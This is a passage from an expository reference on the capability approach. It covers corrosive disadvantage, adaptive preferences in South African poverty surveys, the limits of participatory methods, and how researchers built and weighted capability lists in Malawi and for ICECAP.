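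A corrosive disadvantage is one that causes others. A formerly homeless interviewee had grown up poor in a slum, in what he called a drunken family, but with a supportive community. The government then demolished the slum and rehoused the family, who lost their community and became homeless as a result. His story fits what Wolff told Berges about British slum clearance in the 1960s and 1970s. The clearances gave people better heating and sanitation but isolated many of them, leading to loneliness, ill health and dependence on alcohol or drugs.

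A fertile functioning is one that helps secure others. Wolff and de-Shalit's main candidate is affiliation, or having people to rely on. A social worker who looked after teenage girls who had fled their homes said that even the girls' housing and food depended on their ability to form relationships. Speaking the local language may be another. The book mentions alcoholic immigrants from Russia who could not follow treatment courses in Israel because the group discussions were in Hebrew. One asked to go to prison for eighteen months so that he would have to complete such a course, but his Hebrew was still too poor.

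These ideas help governments set priorities without first agreeing on how much each functioning matters. The worst off are often easy to identify because disadvantages cluster. Wolff and de-Shalit compare an unemployed person who does badly in most categories with a city trader who does well in everything except play. Only someone who gave play extreme importance would consider the trader worse off, so officials can help the unemployed person first even if they disagree about the relative importance of health and friendship.

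Officials who know that isolation is causing ill health and homelessness have reason to deal with it early, even if they consider health more important. Wolff and de-Shalit suggest paying for clubs and social activities, which are fairly cheap and open to everyone, so nobody has to identify themselves as needy. Their long-term aim is to break up clusters of disadvantage until it is no longer clear who is worst off overall, which they regard as a large step towards equality.

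The approach depends on knowing what causes what, and interviews can only suggest this. People who worked with the disadvantaged said that loss of community caused poverty, but also that poverty and illness caused isolation. Some cancer patients said that people they knew had suddenly begun to ignore them. Wolff accepts that social scientists have to establish which disadvantages are corrosive and which functionings are fertile. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews worries that governments could use the difficulty of this research as an excuse for doing little.

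Corrosiveness and fertility are good reasons for giving something priority, but they cannot be the only ones. An old man in severe pain near the end of his life may have a disadvantage that causes few others, and a government that considered only knock-on effects would put him last. Officials also have to decide which effects matter, since a problem that causes many small inconveniences may deserve less attention than one that shortens lives.

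### Nussbaum's qualified endorsement

Nussbaum discussed *Disadvantage* in her 2011 book *Creating Capabilities*. According to de-Shalit and Wolff's *On Fertile Functionings* (2013), she endorsed the ideas of security, corrosive disadvantage and fertile functioning, with qualifications and some criticisms. She also renamed security "capability security", which fits her preference for capability over functioning as the political goal.

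Wolff and de-Shalit had avoided the word "capability" partly because they doubted that Sen's example of voluntary fasting, which is rare, justified the extra difficulty of measuring opportunities. They also thought capability theorists had left the idea of opportunity too vague. The single mother in Wolff's example has the opportunity to work in some sense, but only if she accepts the long commute and whatever her children lose as a result. Wolff and de-Shalit therefore define disadvantage as a lack of "genuine opportunities for secure functionings". Whether an opportunity is genuine depends partly on what a person would have to sacrifice to take it. This definition leaves people as free to choose as Nussbaum's does, so the two positions are more similar than their different terms suggest.

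The 2013 reply gives drug addiction, homelessness and, possibly, uncontrollable debt as examples of corrosive disadvantages. It says that researchers increasingly regard self-control as a fertile functioning, and describes its authors' earlier view of affiliation and friendship as speculation.

Debt and addiction matter because they damage several capabilities on Nussbaum's list at once, such as health, relationships and control over one's environment, though neither is the opposite of any single one. An interviewer who hears that debt is ruining someone's life can record it as a cause and ask what the person has lost because of it. She should not force the answer into an existing category or discard it because it fits none.

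## Checking whether deprivation or pressure has shaped the answers

Years of hardship can lower a person's standards, so that she gives a sincere but distorted answer about what matters. People may also change their answers on purpose to please an interviewer, a neighbour or a possible donor. Researchers need different checks for these two problems because people who answer under pressure, unlike those who have adapted to hardship, often do not believe what they say.

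Clark and Qizilbash looked for adaptation in the 2001 Essentials of Life survey, which included open and closed questions as well as questions about people's own living conditions. They could therefore compare people's open answers with their closed ones, and people's standards with how they lived.

### Comparing open answers with closed ones

A respondent might leave leisure out of her open answer but call it necessary once the interviewer names it. She may have raised her standard after hearing of a better alternative. When many people do this, adaptation may explain it.

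At first sight, this is what happened in 2001. In the open part of the interview, people mostly named basic things, and leisure came only 15th. When interviewers later named 20 dimensions, about 87% of those who answered said leisure was necessary to get by, and about 89% said the same of taking part in community life, the two lowest figures on the list.

Clark and Qizilbash do not regard this as hard evidence of adaptation, because the survey's design could have produced the same result. The opening question asked only for bare essentials, and interviewers stopped at four answers. A woman who could think of twelve would therefore have named only four, probably the most urgent, and could then have endorsed the other eight when the interviewer read them out.

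Some people may also have said yes to everything, and the 20 dimensions included no dummy entry like the one Wolff and de-Shalit used to catch this. A different result would not have ruled out adaptation either, because someone who has adapted deeply may reject leisure even after the interviewer names it. The comparison detects adaptation only when mentioning a dimension is enough to undo it.

Clark and Qizilbash suggest improving this check in future work by comparing levels instead of dimensions. In the open part of the survey, people said in their own words how much of each thing a person needs to get by, and in the closed part they chose a level from a list. If a man says that one room with a roof is enough and then chooses a brick house from the list, he has raised his standard. The limit of four answers or a habit of saying yes would not easily explain the change.

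### Comparing people's standards with how they live

Another approach is to check whether poor people set lower standards than everyone else. This requires deciding who is poor, but Clark and Qizilbash wanted to use the survey answers to define poverty, so they could not use the same definition to test whether those answers were reliable. Instead they took one dimension at a time and checked whether people who were badly off in that dimension set a lower cut-off for it. They did this for housing, health care and education, where the questions about standards closely matched the questions about living conditions.

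People's housing standards varied with their circumstances. Of the 238 people living in shacks, 67% said that a shack was enough to get by, compared with 26% of the 643 people living in a house or flat. Clark and Qizilbash consider this suggestive but not conclusive evidence of adaptation.

The health figures are different. Among the 474 people who had received no care in their last serious illness, about 88% still said that a person needs a clinic, a public hospital or something better. The share was almost the same among the 378 people who had used a clinic or similar service. If going without care had lowered people's standards, the share should have been smaller among those who had received none. However, the survey recorded whether people had received care, not whether they could have. More than half of the sample had received none, and some of them may have lived near a clinic and decided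 to stay at home, in which case they had no deprivation to adapt to.

In education, the most common answer was matric, the South African certificate for completing secondary school. This was true of every group, even people who had never been to school. Clark and Qizilbash conclude that these figures, like those for health, do not suggest adaptation. But the share of people who would accept less than matric varies with their own schooling.

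| Respondent's own education | Number of people | Less than the certificate is enough | The certificate is needed | More than the certificate is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never been to school | 92 | 52% | 42% | 5% |
| A little primary school | 95 | 55% | 38% | 7% |
| Most of primary school | 237 | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| Standard 6 or 7 | 167 | 42% | 50% | 8% |
| Standard 8 or 9 | 174 | 44% | 48% | 9% |
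| School-leaving certificate | 111 | 29% | 64% | 7% |
| Diploma, technikon or university | 46 | 41% | 41% | 17% |

About half of people with no more than primary schooling would accept less than the certificate, compared with only 29% of those who hold it. People with higher qualifications do not fit the pattern, though there were only 46 of them. Education therefore looks more like housing than health, although the differences are smaller.

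Barr and Clark (2010) reported similar results in *Do the Poor Adapt to Low Income, Minimal Education and Ill-health?* People with more education thought a person needs more education to get by, and people with higher incomes or richer neighbours thought a person needs more income. Health was again the exception. People with more ill or disabled neighbours set a higher standard for health, perhaps because they had seen what illness does to a family.

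Some poverty researchers ask the public which items are essential for an acceptable standard of living, then count people as poor if they cannot afford those items. This method would understate poverty if people stopped regarding things as essential because so many had to do without them. Wright and Noble (2012) examined this problem using national evidence from South Africa in *Does Widespread Lack Undermine the Socially Perceived Necessities Approach to Defining Poverty?* They found a strong link between owning an item and calling it essential, but concluded that on balance the method remains valid.

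*Socially Perceived Necessities in South Africa* (Wright, 2011) reports that for 28 of the 36 items the public regarded as necessities, fewer people owned the item than called it essential. If, for example, half the population owns something and 70% call it essential, at least 20% must consider it essential without owning it. Those people have not adapted to being without it, though others may have.

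### Adaptation or experience

The housing figures have another possible explanation. Interviewers asked what a person needs to get by. People who live in shacks know more than homeowners about getting by in one, so those who say that a shack is enough may be reporting that they manage. Homeowners who say that it is not enough may never have tried living in one, in which case their answers are less reliable.

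The survey cannot show which explanation is right. Twenty-six percent of 643 is about 167 people, slightly more than the 160 shack dwellers who gave the same answer, so the view that a shack is enough was not limited to people who lived in one. The word "shack" also covers both dry, solid buildings and leaking ones, so people may have had different buildings in mind. Clark and Qizilbash suggest asking what kind of shack a person needs.

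Experience explains the education figures less convincingly. Someone who never went to school knows that people can survive without schooling, but she may not know what it would have made possible.

Low standards can also reflect taste. A man who says that a traditional healer is enough may prefer healers to doctors. Clark and Qizilbash accept that comparing cut-offs cannot separate taste from adaptation, and add that a taste may itself result from adaptation. Asking people for their reasons helps a little. In *Multidimensional Adult and Child Poverty in India*, Pomati, Nandy and colleagues (2024) report a pilot survey in the Indian state of Telangana. They asked households why they lacked an item, and counted them as deprived only if they had no choice. This separates people who cannot afford an item from people who say they do not want it, but does not show whether the second group has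 adapted.

Information on how long people had lived in their circumstances would help more. The 2001 survey did not collect this information, and Clark and Qizilbash think a serious test of adaptation needs it. Someone who moved into a shack last month has had little time to get used to it, so habit is an unlikely explanation if newcomers accept shacks as often as long-term residents do. Habit becomes more likely if acceptance rises with length of residence, although the people who most disliked shacks may also have moved out.

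Researchers could avoid this last problem by interviewing the same people before and after they move. Suppose a woman who thought a shack was enough moves into a brick house. If she thought so because she knew from experience that people can manage in a shack, her answer should stay the same. If her standard had fallen to fit her circumstances, it should rise now that they have improved. A cheaper substitute is to ask people who live in houses whether they have ever lived in a shack.

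### Distortions that come from the exercise itself

People who expect a visitor to bring help have a reason to ask for whatever the visitor can provide. Researchers should suspect that this has shaped answers when they match the organisation's known work, for example when everyone who talks to a sewing charity asks for a sewing machine. Conradie and Robeyns (2013), in *Aspirations and human development interventions*, admit that some women may have joined the Khayelitsha programme to see what they could get from it.

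One of the programme's early questions offers a partial remedy. It asked each woman to imagine a birthday celebration many years ahead, after a good and happy life, and to say what she had achieved. A charity cannot supply a whole life, so the question gives people less reason to ask for equipment. The aspirations that women voiced in the first survey included having a child, having a wedding and putting up a tombstone for a dead relative, none of which a sewing project would pay for. Researchers can also keep interviewers separate from funders and, where it is true, tell people that their answers will not affect what they receive. It would not have been true in Alkire's sessions for Oxfam.

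People may also name whatever they think the government will soon supply. Earlier South African studies found this in answers to open questions. A close match between the most common answers and a current government programme, as in 2001, is a sign of this, but weak evidence on its own because governments also try to provide what people need. The evidence is stronger if the answers change after an announcement, or differ between areas that expect a scheme and similar areas that do not.

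One remedy is to follow the open question with closed questions about things that no ministry delivers. In 2001 only a handful of people named respect unprompted, but about 95% of those who answered endorsed self-worth and respect when interviewers named them. Closed questions do not help if low expectations lead people to ask for little. Neblo (2025) suspects that many citizens in sub-Saharan Africa want democratic reform more than their demands suggest, but concentrate on managing the few choices they can see. If that is right, they may respond strongly to a small signal that something better is possible. An interviewer could test this by describing what a similar town already has and repeating the question.

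A group discussion may look deliberative, the strongest of Crocker's grades of participation, while one or two powerful members decide the outcome. The HDCA briefing note warns that acting on the resulting consensus can give more power to the people who manipulated the exercise.

People who say one thing in a meeting and another in private may have been dominated, but they may also have changed their minds because they heard a good argument. To tell the difference, a researcher can ask members for their views privately before the discussion and again a few days later. Those who were convinced will probably keep their new view, while those who merely gave way will probably return to the old one. In the Khayelitsha programme, which used part of this design, women first voiced their aspirations individually, and in 2008 another round of individual interviews came before a group discussion.

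Secret voting is a simple remedy for pressure. In a field experiment for a student project in Cabo Delgado, Mozambique, Borne (2023) compared secret ballots with votes by show of hands on local public investments. The secret ballots led to choices that better matched the general population's interests, and they increased trust in local leaders. A group can still discuss the options openly before it votes, so its members can hear each other's reasons.

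Facilitators can influence answers through their wording or manner. This may have happened if participants repeat the facilitator's phrases, or if similar groups reach different conclusions under different facilitators. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu's *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (2011) reports a field experiment in São Tomé and Príncipe in which discussion leaders affected the conclusions that groups reached.

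This does not always happen. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues invited a nationally representative sample of Tanzanian voters to discuss what the country should do with its newly discovered natural gas. They heard from experts and talked in small groups. Afterwards they were more in favour of selling gas abroad instead of subsidising fuel at home, among other changes, but the researchers found no evidence that facilitators or fellow participants had distorted the results. The two exercises differed in country and topic, so it is hard to say what protected the Tanzanian one.

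Researchers can measure a facilitator's influence by assigning facilitators to groups at random and comparing the results. They can reduce it with a common script and careful training. Before the 2001 survey, interviewers attended several workshops in Cape Town, and the questionnaire avoided the words "poverty" and "deprivation" because people might find them insulting. Such words could also distort the answers, since a person who feels she has been called deprived may defend her way of life by saying it is good enough.

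### Discounting answers or asking again

A researcher who suspects adaptation can discount the affected answers or ask again under better conditions. Nussbaum favours discounting them. Conradie and Robeyns report her view that a habitual preference not to have something on her list "will not count in the social choice function", the procedure that turns individual preferences into a collective decision.

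The main argument for discounting answers shaped by deprivation or pressure is that counting them can prolong an injustice. Suppose women who were never allowed to go to school say that reading does not matter. If researchers count those answers, the injustice that kept the women from reading may also keep literacy off the list. Discounting the answers by mistake does limited harm if the list only guarantees opportunities, because nobody has to take an opportunity. Discounting is also quick, and researchers can do it where discussion would be dangerous.

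Discounting answers shaped by deprivation or pressure requires a list of valuable capabilities to judge them against. Nussbaum already has such a list, but a researcher who is still looking for one would have to use her own opinions to decide whose opinions count. Begon (2013), in *Policy Without Paternalism*, argues that Nussbaum's account is open to the charge of paternalism because it relies on an independent view of what a flourishing life must contain. Begon tests her own alternative on cases such as disability and asexuality. An asexual person, for example, may place no value on opportunities for sex without having lowered her standards.

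Comfortable people also get used to their circumstances, though researchers look for adaptation among the poor. In the 2001 survey, 17% of the 52 people who had seen a private doctor in their last serious illness thought that a person needs a private doctor to get by, compared with 4% of those who had received no care. A researcher who discounts only the low answers will raise the cut-off.

Sen's remedy for adapted preferences is public debate, in which people examine their own preferences. Conradie and Robeyns prefer this for small projects, which depend on the cooperation of the people whose preferences may have adapted. The Khayelitsha programme combined group discussion with a commitment to act on an aspiration, which Conradie and Robeyns consider a better indication of whether preferences have adapted than words alone. They found no sign of adaptation in the aspirations of the women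 who took part, and suggest that the programme may have prevented it.

This is weak evidence that the discussions worked. The women had voiced ambitious aspirations, such as going to university, before the course began, and local leaders had selected them partly for their potential. Conradie and Robeyns acknowledge that the women might have adapted if they had not taken part, but the study cannot show whether they would have. They also think it very likely that the women's aspirations were lower in absolute terms than those of better-off people.

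A facilitator who asks again after eight weeks of discussing oppression may hear her own views repeated back to her. Conradie and Robeyns question whether it is ethical to encourage aspirations without helping to remove the obstacles, since this may only cause frustration. They compare aspirations to a staircase, because people often aim for the next level only after reaching the one below. A second interview may therefore reveal little unless something in the person's life has improved since the first.

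Despite these risks, asking again is usually better for a researcher drawing up a list, because people can explain or correct their answers. If she cannot ask again, she can report the results with and without the suspect answers. For example, in 2001, 36% of all respondents thought a shack was enough to get by, as did about 25% of those who did not live in one.

She should also state which way adaptation would bias her conclusions. Adaptation would lower the cut-offs people set, so fewer people would count as poor. It therefore cannot explain a finding that many people fall below those cut-offs. Clark and Qizilbash report in *Core Poverty and Extreme Vulnerability in South Africa* that some South Africans set very tough standards for counting someone as poor, and that poverty is considerable even by those standards. If they had found little poverty, adaptation could have been the reason.

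## Turning answers into a list

Once researchers have decided which answers to trust, somebody has to decide which statements mean the same thing, which ones name a means instead of an end, how general the list's entries should be, and how much support an item needs to be included. If the list will be used to calculate a single score, somebody also has to set weights that determine how much each dimension counts. The people who answered the questions seldom make these decisions, so a project that consulted widely can still end up with a list that mostly reflects the analyst's judgement.

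### From statements to entries

MaiMwana, a programme of women's groups in rural Malawi, had cut maternal deaths by 74% in a trial. Its evaluators expected it had also changed women's lives in ways that death rates do not measure, and needed a way to measure these changes. *What is a good life?* (Greco, Skordis-Worrall and colleagues, 2015) describes how they started with focus groups. They invited women at random from those who had given birth in the previous year, and 129 took part in 15 groups. The moderator first asked the women what a good life meant to them, then asked for reasons. If a woman mentioned a decent house, for example, the moderator asked what made a house decent and why it mattered. The team had planned 16 groups but stopped at 15 because the discussions had begun to repeat each other.

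The team transcribed the recordings and translated them word for word into English. The researcher then read the transcripts several times, drew up a set of themes, coded the text by theme, and sorted it into a spreadsheet to see which themes belonged together. This produced six dimensions with 26 narrower entries.

| Dimension | Narrower entries |
|---|---|
| Physical strength | Doing physical work; having enough food; avoiding disease; spacing births |
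| Inner wellbeing | Peace of mind; control over personal matters; freedom from oppression; living without shame; knowledge; good conduct |
| Household wellbeing | Freedom from domestic violence; control over money; a decent house; caring for children and husband; educating the children |
| Community relations | Safety in the village; joining groups; freedom from exclusion and discrimination; respect; access to services |
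| Economic security | Assets; business opportunities; safety nets; coping with shocks |
| Happiness | Satisfaction with life; being happy |

Many statements could have gone under more than one heading. Women wanted to space births because a mother's body needs time to recover and because a large family is a burden when food is scarce. The researchers put this under physical strength. They put domestic violence under household wellbeing, although it also harms a woman's health and state of mind. They wanted entries that did not overlap, but acknowledge that this was not always possible.

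Researchers can check a grouping by having someone else do it independently. Chikumbu, Katiti and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *A more equitable approach to economic evaluation*, which used interviews with 34 people in Malawi and 34 in Tanzania. A separate team analysed each country's interviews, and the teams compared results only after both had finished. One team found ten themes and the other eight, and these were similar enough to merge into a single list of eight. Unlike the earlier Malawian list, the merged list has an entry for faith and spirituality. This difference may not come from the grouping, because the newer study included men and older people, and its interviewers asked about religion directly.

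Separating means from ends proved harder. One woman in the focus groups said that the goodness of life is "to have money to buy fertilizer". Money and fertilizer are both means, yet the final list includes assets and business opportunities, because Greco and colleagues could not separate what influences a good life from what makes it up. Clark similarly concluded from his South African interviews that the lines between goods, functionings and happiness are less clear than Sen implies.

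Mixing means and ends does little harm if people only discuss the list, but it matters more if they use the list to calculate a score, because a means and its end may then both count. In the index the Malawi team later built, a mosquito net counts under avoiding disease if a woman uses it, and again under economic security if she owns it.

The more general a list's entries are, the more universal the list appears. Greco and colleagues compared their list with five others, including Nussbaum's, and concluded from the considerable overlap that some aspects of a good life belong in any assessment. But a heading as broad as "community relations" will match something on almost any list. Narrower entries match less well. For example, the women highly valued being able to space births, but this does not appear explicitly in *Voices of the Poor*. Keeping both the broad headings and the narrower entries,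 as the Malawi team did, lets readers see how far the lists agree on specifics.

Entries can also disappear after the list is finished. Good conduct (*khalidwe* in Chichewa) means behaving honourably and within social norms, and one woman said it was more important than health. *Setting the Weights* (Greco, 2016) presents the index that followed. It also has 26 narrower entries, but good conduct is no longer among them and land is now a separate entry. Readers can discover these changes only by comparing the two tables. Researchers could make such changes clear by publishing a record of every entry they merged, moved or dropped, with the reason.

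### Clark and Qizilbash's 95% rule

An inclusion rule specifies how much support an item needs to enter the list. The Malawi team set no minimum and counted every "being and doing" that the women valued. Clark and Qizilbash set a very high minimum for the 20 dimensions that interviewers named in the 2001 Essentials of Life survey.

Their reason was that poverty is vague. If you give a poor person a penny, she is still poor, and the same is true of the next penny. Yet after enough pennies she is clearly not poor, so there is no exact point at which poverty ends. The philosopher Kit Fine proposed that a statement containing a vague word is definitely true only if it is true under every reasonable way of making the word precise. Following Fine, Clark and Qizilbash call a dimension "core" if it belongs to every reasonable account of poverty. A person is "core poor" if she is definitely poor in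 at least one core dimension. Someone who is starving in a famine is therefore core poor even if she has a good house.

Clark and Qizilbash relied on their respondents to find out which accounts of poverty are reasonable. If every respondent's view counts as reasonable, a dimension is core only when everyone endorses it, and no dimension in the survey had unanimous support. Clark and Qizilbash wanted to allow for interviewing errors and a few unusual answers, so they took "every reasonable account" to mean near-unanimous endorsement and tried three thresholds. They rounded to whole percentages, so an item with 94.5% support passes the 95% threshold.

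| Rule | Support needed before rounding | Items kept, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.5% | 0 |
| 95% | 94.5% | 12 |
| 90% | 89.5% | 18 |

The 12 items that pass the 95% rule are, from most to least support, clean water, housing, jobs, health, education, access to health care, religion, nutrition, freedom, safety, self-worth and respect, and survival. Clark and Qizilbash preferred this rule because the 99% rule kept nothing and the 90% rule kept almost everything. This is a weak justification, since they chose the rule by its results. They admit the choice is somewhat arbitrary, because "near-unanimous" is vague.

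Survival came last of the 12 items, with 95.46%. About one in 22 of those who answered did not regard it as necessary to get by. Few of them can have meant this literally, so some probably misunderstood the question or had their answers recorded wrongly. If errors alone can lower an item's score by four or five percentage points, a 99% rule will reject everything, and a 95% rule may accept or reject items according to how clearly the interviewer explained them.

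An item that fails the rule may still be a dimension of poverty. Clark and Qizilbash suggest that a dimension is admissible, meaning it belongs to some reasonable account of poverty, if even a small proportion of people regard it as a dimension of poverty. Leisure, with 87% support, easily meets that standard. Their stricter rule selects the dimensions that hardly anyone disputes, which suits a study of unambiguous poverty. A council that wanted to know what residents value would need a much lower threshold.

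### The 5% rule for cut-offs

Clark and Qizilbash reasoned that if they can ignore up to 5% of respondents when deciding which dimensions are core, they can also ignore a cut-off that fewer than 5% choose. Any level that at least 5% consider just enough to get by therefore counts as a reasonable cut-off, and only someone below the lowest of these levels is definitely poor.

In housing, 0.2% of respondents thought a person could get by with no home, 1.8% chose a traditional dwelling and 36% chose a shack. A shack is therefore the lowest reasonable cut-off, and anyone who is homeless or lives in a traditional dwelling is definitely poor. In education, 2% thought no schooling was enough and 6% chose one to three years, so only people with no schooling are definitely poor.

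The answers about water showed a flaw in the rule. About 5.1% thought a dam or standing water was enough, but only 2.9% chose a protected spring, well or borehole, which is a better source. Applied literally, the rule accepts a dam or standing water but rejects the better sources. Clark and Qizilbash fixed this by also accepting every level between the lowest and highest ones that pass.

Clark and Qizilbash call their results "not robust" because other thresholds that seem just as natural give very different pictures of poverty. For example, only homeless people are definitely poor in housing under a 1% rule, while anyone without at least a public standpipe or a water tanker is definitely poor in water under a 10% rule. They suggest that researchers could report results under both a stricter and a looser threshold.

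Another problem is that people in traditional dwellings had almost no say in the rule that classed their homes as inadequate. Only one of the 932 respondents in Clark and Qizilbash's table on housing lived in such a dwelling. Yet when Clark and Qizilbash applied their rules to national figures from 1993, the core poor included the 10.3% of South African households that lived in traditional dwellings.

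### What changes when the three communities count separately

The 95% rule pools all respondents, and 60% of them lived in Kwanonqaba. Clark and Qizilbash also report the support for each item in each community, so readers can work out which items other rules would have kept. The following recount, which is this reference's own, keeps their threshold of 94.5% and changes only how the communities are combined. The table shows eight of the 20 items.

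| Item | Kwanonqaba (568 people) | Murraysburg (313) | Khubus (60) | All respondents | Average of the three communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean water | 94.77% | 100% | 100% | 96.87% | 98.26% |
| Education | 94.96% | 97.44% | 100% | 96.13% | 97.47% |
| Housing | 94.60% | 100% | 98.33% | 96.66% | 97.64% |
| Survival | 94.41% | 96.45% | 100% | 95.46% | 96.95% |
| Family and friends | 92.07% | 97.44% | 100% | 94.40% | 96.50% |
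| Sanitation | 89.69% | 97.13% | 98.33% | 92.77% | 95.05% |
| Community life | 84.77% | 93.61% | 96.67% | 88.51% | 91.68% |
| Leisure | 82.19% | 92.65% | 98.33% | 86.76% | 91.06% |

"Family and friends" shows how much the method of combining matters. In the pooled figure, each community counts in proportion to its number of interviews:

(0.604 × 92.07) + (0.332 × 97.44) + (0.064 × 100) ≈ 94.4%

If the three communities count equally, the result is higher:

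(92.07 + 97.44 + 100) ÷ 3 = 96.5%

Giving the communities equal weight keeps 18 of the 20 items, all but leisure and community life. Requiring 94.5% in every community keeps only clean water, education and housing. Weighting the communities by their approximate populations (8,300, 5,900 and 800) keeps 14, because "family and friends" and "infrastructure" just pass. The same answers therefore produce a list of 3, 12, 14 or 18 items, depending on the rule.

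Family and friends missed the pooled threshold by a tenth of a percentage point, which is about one person in a sample of 941. Chance alone produces much larger differences. For an item with 95% support, the usual 95% margin of sampling error is

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 941) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 points either way. The true margin is probably larger, because some people did not answer every question. Ten of the 20 items lie within 1.4 points of the threshold, five above it and five below. If the researchers had repeated the survey with different residents, several of these items could have changed places.

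Pooling also does little to protect a small community, because a minority can block an item only if it has enough respondents. If everyone answers, an item can meet the 95% rule with up to 51 dissenters among the 941 people. An item would therefore still count as core if 51 of the 60 respondents in Khubus (85%) rejected it and everyone elsewhere accepted it. In Kwanonqaba, 52 dissenters, only 9% of the sample, could exclude an item that everyone else accepted.

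The alternatives have their own drawbacks. If the communities are weighted equally, each respondent in Khubus counts more than nine times as much as one in Kwanonqaba, and a few answers can easily sway a sample of 60. Requiring near-unanimity in every community means that mistakes in one community's data can exclude an item. Kwanonqaba alone excludes 15 items under this rule, and Clark and Qizilbash think data collection may have been slightly poorer there. They also note that its residents came from many parts of South Africa, so some of the disagreement may be real.

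Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by choosing the rule before they see the results and publishing how much support each item received in each community. If support for an item differs greatly between communities, they can go back and ask why, or keep a short common list and let each community add to it.

### Setting weights in Malawi

Some uses of a list, such as giving priority to fertile functionings, do not need weights. But the Malawi team wanted one number for each woman, to compare women who had taken part in MaiMwana with those who had not.

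In *Development, Validity, and Reliability of the Women's Capabilities Index*, Greco, Skordis-Worrall and Mills (2018) report that they first turned the 26 entries into survey questions that produced 72 variables. Twenty women tested the questions by thinking aloud as they answered and repeating each question in their own words. Interviewers then surveyed 258 mothers in 2010. Greco calculated the index with four sets of weights to see whether the choice of weights made a difference.

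The simplest set of weights treated all six dimensions equally. For another, the focus groups discussed how important each dimension was and agreed on how many beans to give it, up to ten. For a third, the women in the survey ranked the dimensions from one to six. The last came from principal component analysis, a statistical technique that gives most weight to the variables that best capture the differences between people. The table below leaves out that set because it weights individual variables rather than whole dimensions. Bean scores are shown as shares of their total.

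| Dimension | Equal weights | Beans | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical strength | 16.7% | 17.5% | 29% |
| Household wellbeing | 16.7% | 17.3% | 19% |
| Community relations | 16.7% | 17.3% | 14% |
| Happiness | 16.7% | 16.2% | 5% |
| Inner wellbeing | 16.7% | 16.1% | 24% |
| Economic security | 16.7% | 15.5% | 10% |

The beans produced almost equal weights because the women did not have to choose between dimensions. A group could give ten beans to every dimension, and some did. No group gave any dimension fewer than seven, so the bean weights put every woman in the same fifth of the sample as equal weights did.

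The ranking weights are less informative than they look, because they depend only on the order of the dimensions' average ranks. The dimension with the best average rank gets six points, the next gets five, and so on down to one, and each score is then divided by the total of 21. Physical strength gets 6/21, or 29%, and happiness gets 1/21, or 5%. Happiness would have received 5% whether the women thought it slightly less important than the other dimensions or hardly important at all. With these weights, 73% of women stayed in the same fifth as with equal weights.

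Only 55% of women stayed in the same fifth under the statistical weights, the lowest share for any set of weights. Greco classed women as worst off if they scored below 60% of the median. Equal, bean and ranking weights each put 10–11% of women below that line, while the statistical weights put fewer than 7% there and missed 44% of those identified by equal weights. Principal component analysis is a poor way to set weights for a capability list because it measures how people differ, not what they value. If every woman in a district lacked clean water, access to clean water would get no weight.

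Greco prefers the beans because the weights came from open discussion. The women found ranking difficult, since they valued everything on the list. Ranking may work better elsewhere. A Swedish survey, *Towards capability-adjusted life years in public health and social welfare*, found that people could rank capabilities if they had clear instructions. In *Outcomes in Economic Evaluations of Public Health Interventions*, Greco, Lorgelly and Yamabhai (2016) recommend equal weights for projects with little time or money.

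Even when the six groups are weighted equally, the weight of each entry depends on how the analyst grouped them. Happiness has two entries, so each carries 8.3% of the total. Household wellbeing has five, so each carries 3.3%. Being satisfied with life therefore counts two and a half times as much as being free from domestic violence, although the women made no such judgement. Grouping may also have influenced the women's own scores. Economic security came last in the bean exercise, a surprising result among subsistence farmers, perhaps because having enough food was listed under physical strength.

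The choice of participants matters as well as the method. Mitchell, Roberts and colleagues (2016), in *Applications of the Capability Approach in the Health Field*, describe an American study of poverty among people with psychiatric disorders. One focus group of people with these disorders and another of care providers and researchers each ranked seven capabilities, and the study used two methods to convert the rankings into weights. Measured poverty varied with both the ranking and the conversion method.

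### ICECAP

Health economists in Britain used a different method for ICECAP, a family of short questionnaires for judging whether health and social care is worth its cost. To develop ICECAP-O, the version for older people, they first interviewed 40 people aged 65 and over who lived in private households (Helter, Coast and colleagues, 2019, *Capability instruments in economic evaluations of health-related interventions*). They grouped the answers into themes and kept five attributes: attachment, role, enjoyment, security and control. ICECAP-A, the version for all adults, drew on 36 interviews and has stability, attachment, achievement, autonomy and enjoyment as its attributes.

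Each of the five attributes has four levels, from full capability to none. A list this short makes valuation manageable because it gives only 1,024 (4⁵) possible combinations of levels. The 26 entries on the Malawian list would give about 67 million, even with just two levels each.

The developers set the values by best–worst scaling. A respondent reads a description of a life, with one level for each attribute, and picks its best and worst features. If the description combines plenty of love and friendship with no independence and a little enjoyment, a respondent might pick the friendship as best and the lack of independence as worst. After many people have judged many descriptions, researchers can estimate a value for every level of every attribute. They can then tell, for example, whether moving from no control to a little control matters more than moving from a lot to complete control,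 which they can't learn from beans or rankings.

Economists disagree about what these values mean. Greco reports that Joanna Coast, who led the work on ICECAP-O, regards the answers as value judgements because respondents do not have to trade one attribute for another. Richard Cookson thinks the method is closer to ordinary preference measurement than to the capability approach. Cookson has a point, since people answer alone and never have to defend their choices, whereas the women in Malawi had to defend theirs when they agreed on the beans. But unlike the beans, picking a best and a worst feature forces people to distinguish between features.

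ICECAP has had more official use than most capability measures. Helter and colleagues note that the Dutch health care institute recommends ICECAP-O for evaluating long-term care, and that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends it for some decisions. But ICECAP's short list reflects the people its developers interviewed. ICECAP-A has no entry for having enough food, which Greco and colleagues attribute to people in rich countries taking food for granted. Chikumbu and colleagues report that when researchers tried ICECAP-A with arthritis patients in Tanzania, autonomy and enjoyment did not resonate with people there. Translating the questionnaire into Swahili does not change its attributes, which were based on interviews with British people.

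## Deciding who has the last word

In 2007, researchers drawing up a capability list for the British government showed a draft to members of the public. The participants broadly agreed with it but did not support the entry on forming and joining a trade union, which the researchers kept anyway.

Whether they were right depends on what consultation can do for a list. It can inform the list by providing evidence, which other evidence can outweigh. It can also justify the list, if people's agreement is what makes it acceptable, and then whoever writes the list cannot simply overrule them. Sen wants the public to choose the capabilities, while Nussbaum thinks a philosopher can identify the central ones and leave the public to specify them.

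### The case for letting the public decide

The democratic case has three premises. One is that people have authority over the standards others apply to them. A government that uses a capability list to set budgets exercises power over its citizens, so they should have a say in what the list contains. Crocker bases this premise on the value of agency. A woman may be healthy and well fed but lack agency because other people make every important decision for her, and a better list from a philosopher would not give her that agency.

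People also know their own circumstances. No theorist can know the conditions of every society or foresee how they will change, and her own upbringing affects what she notices.

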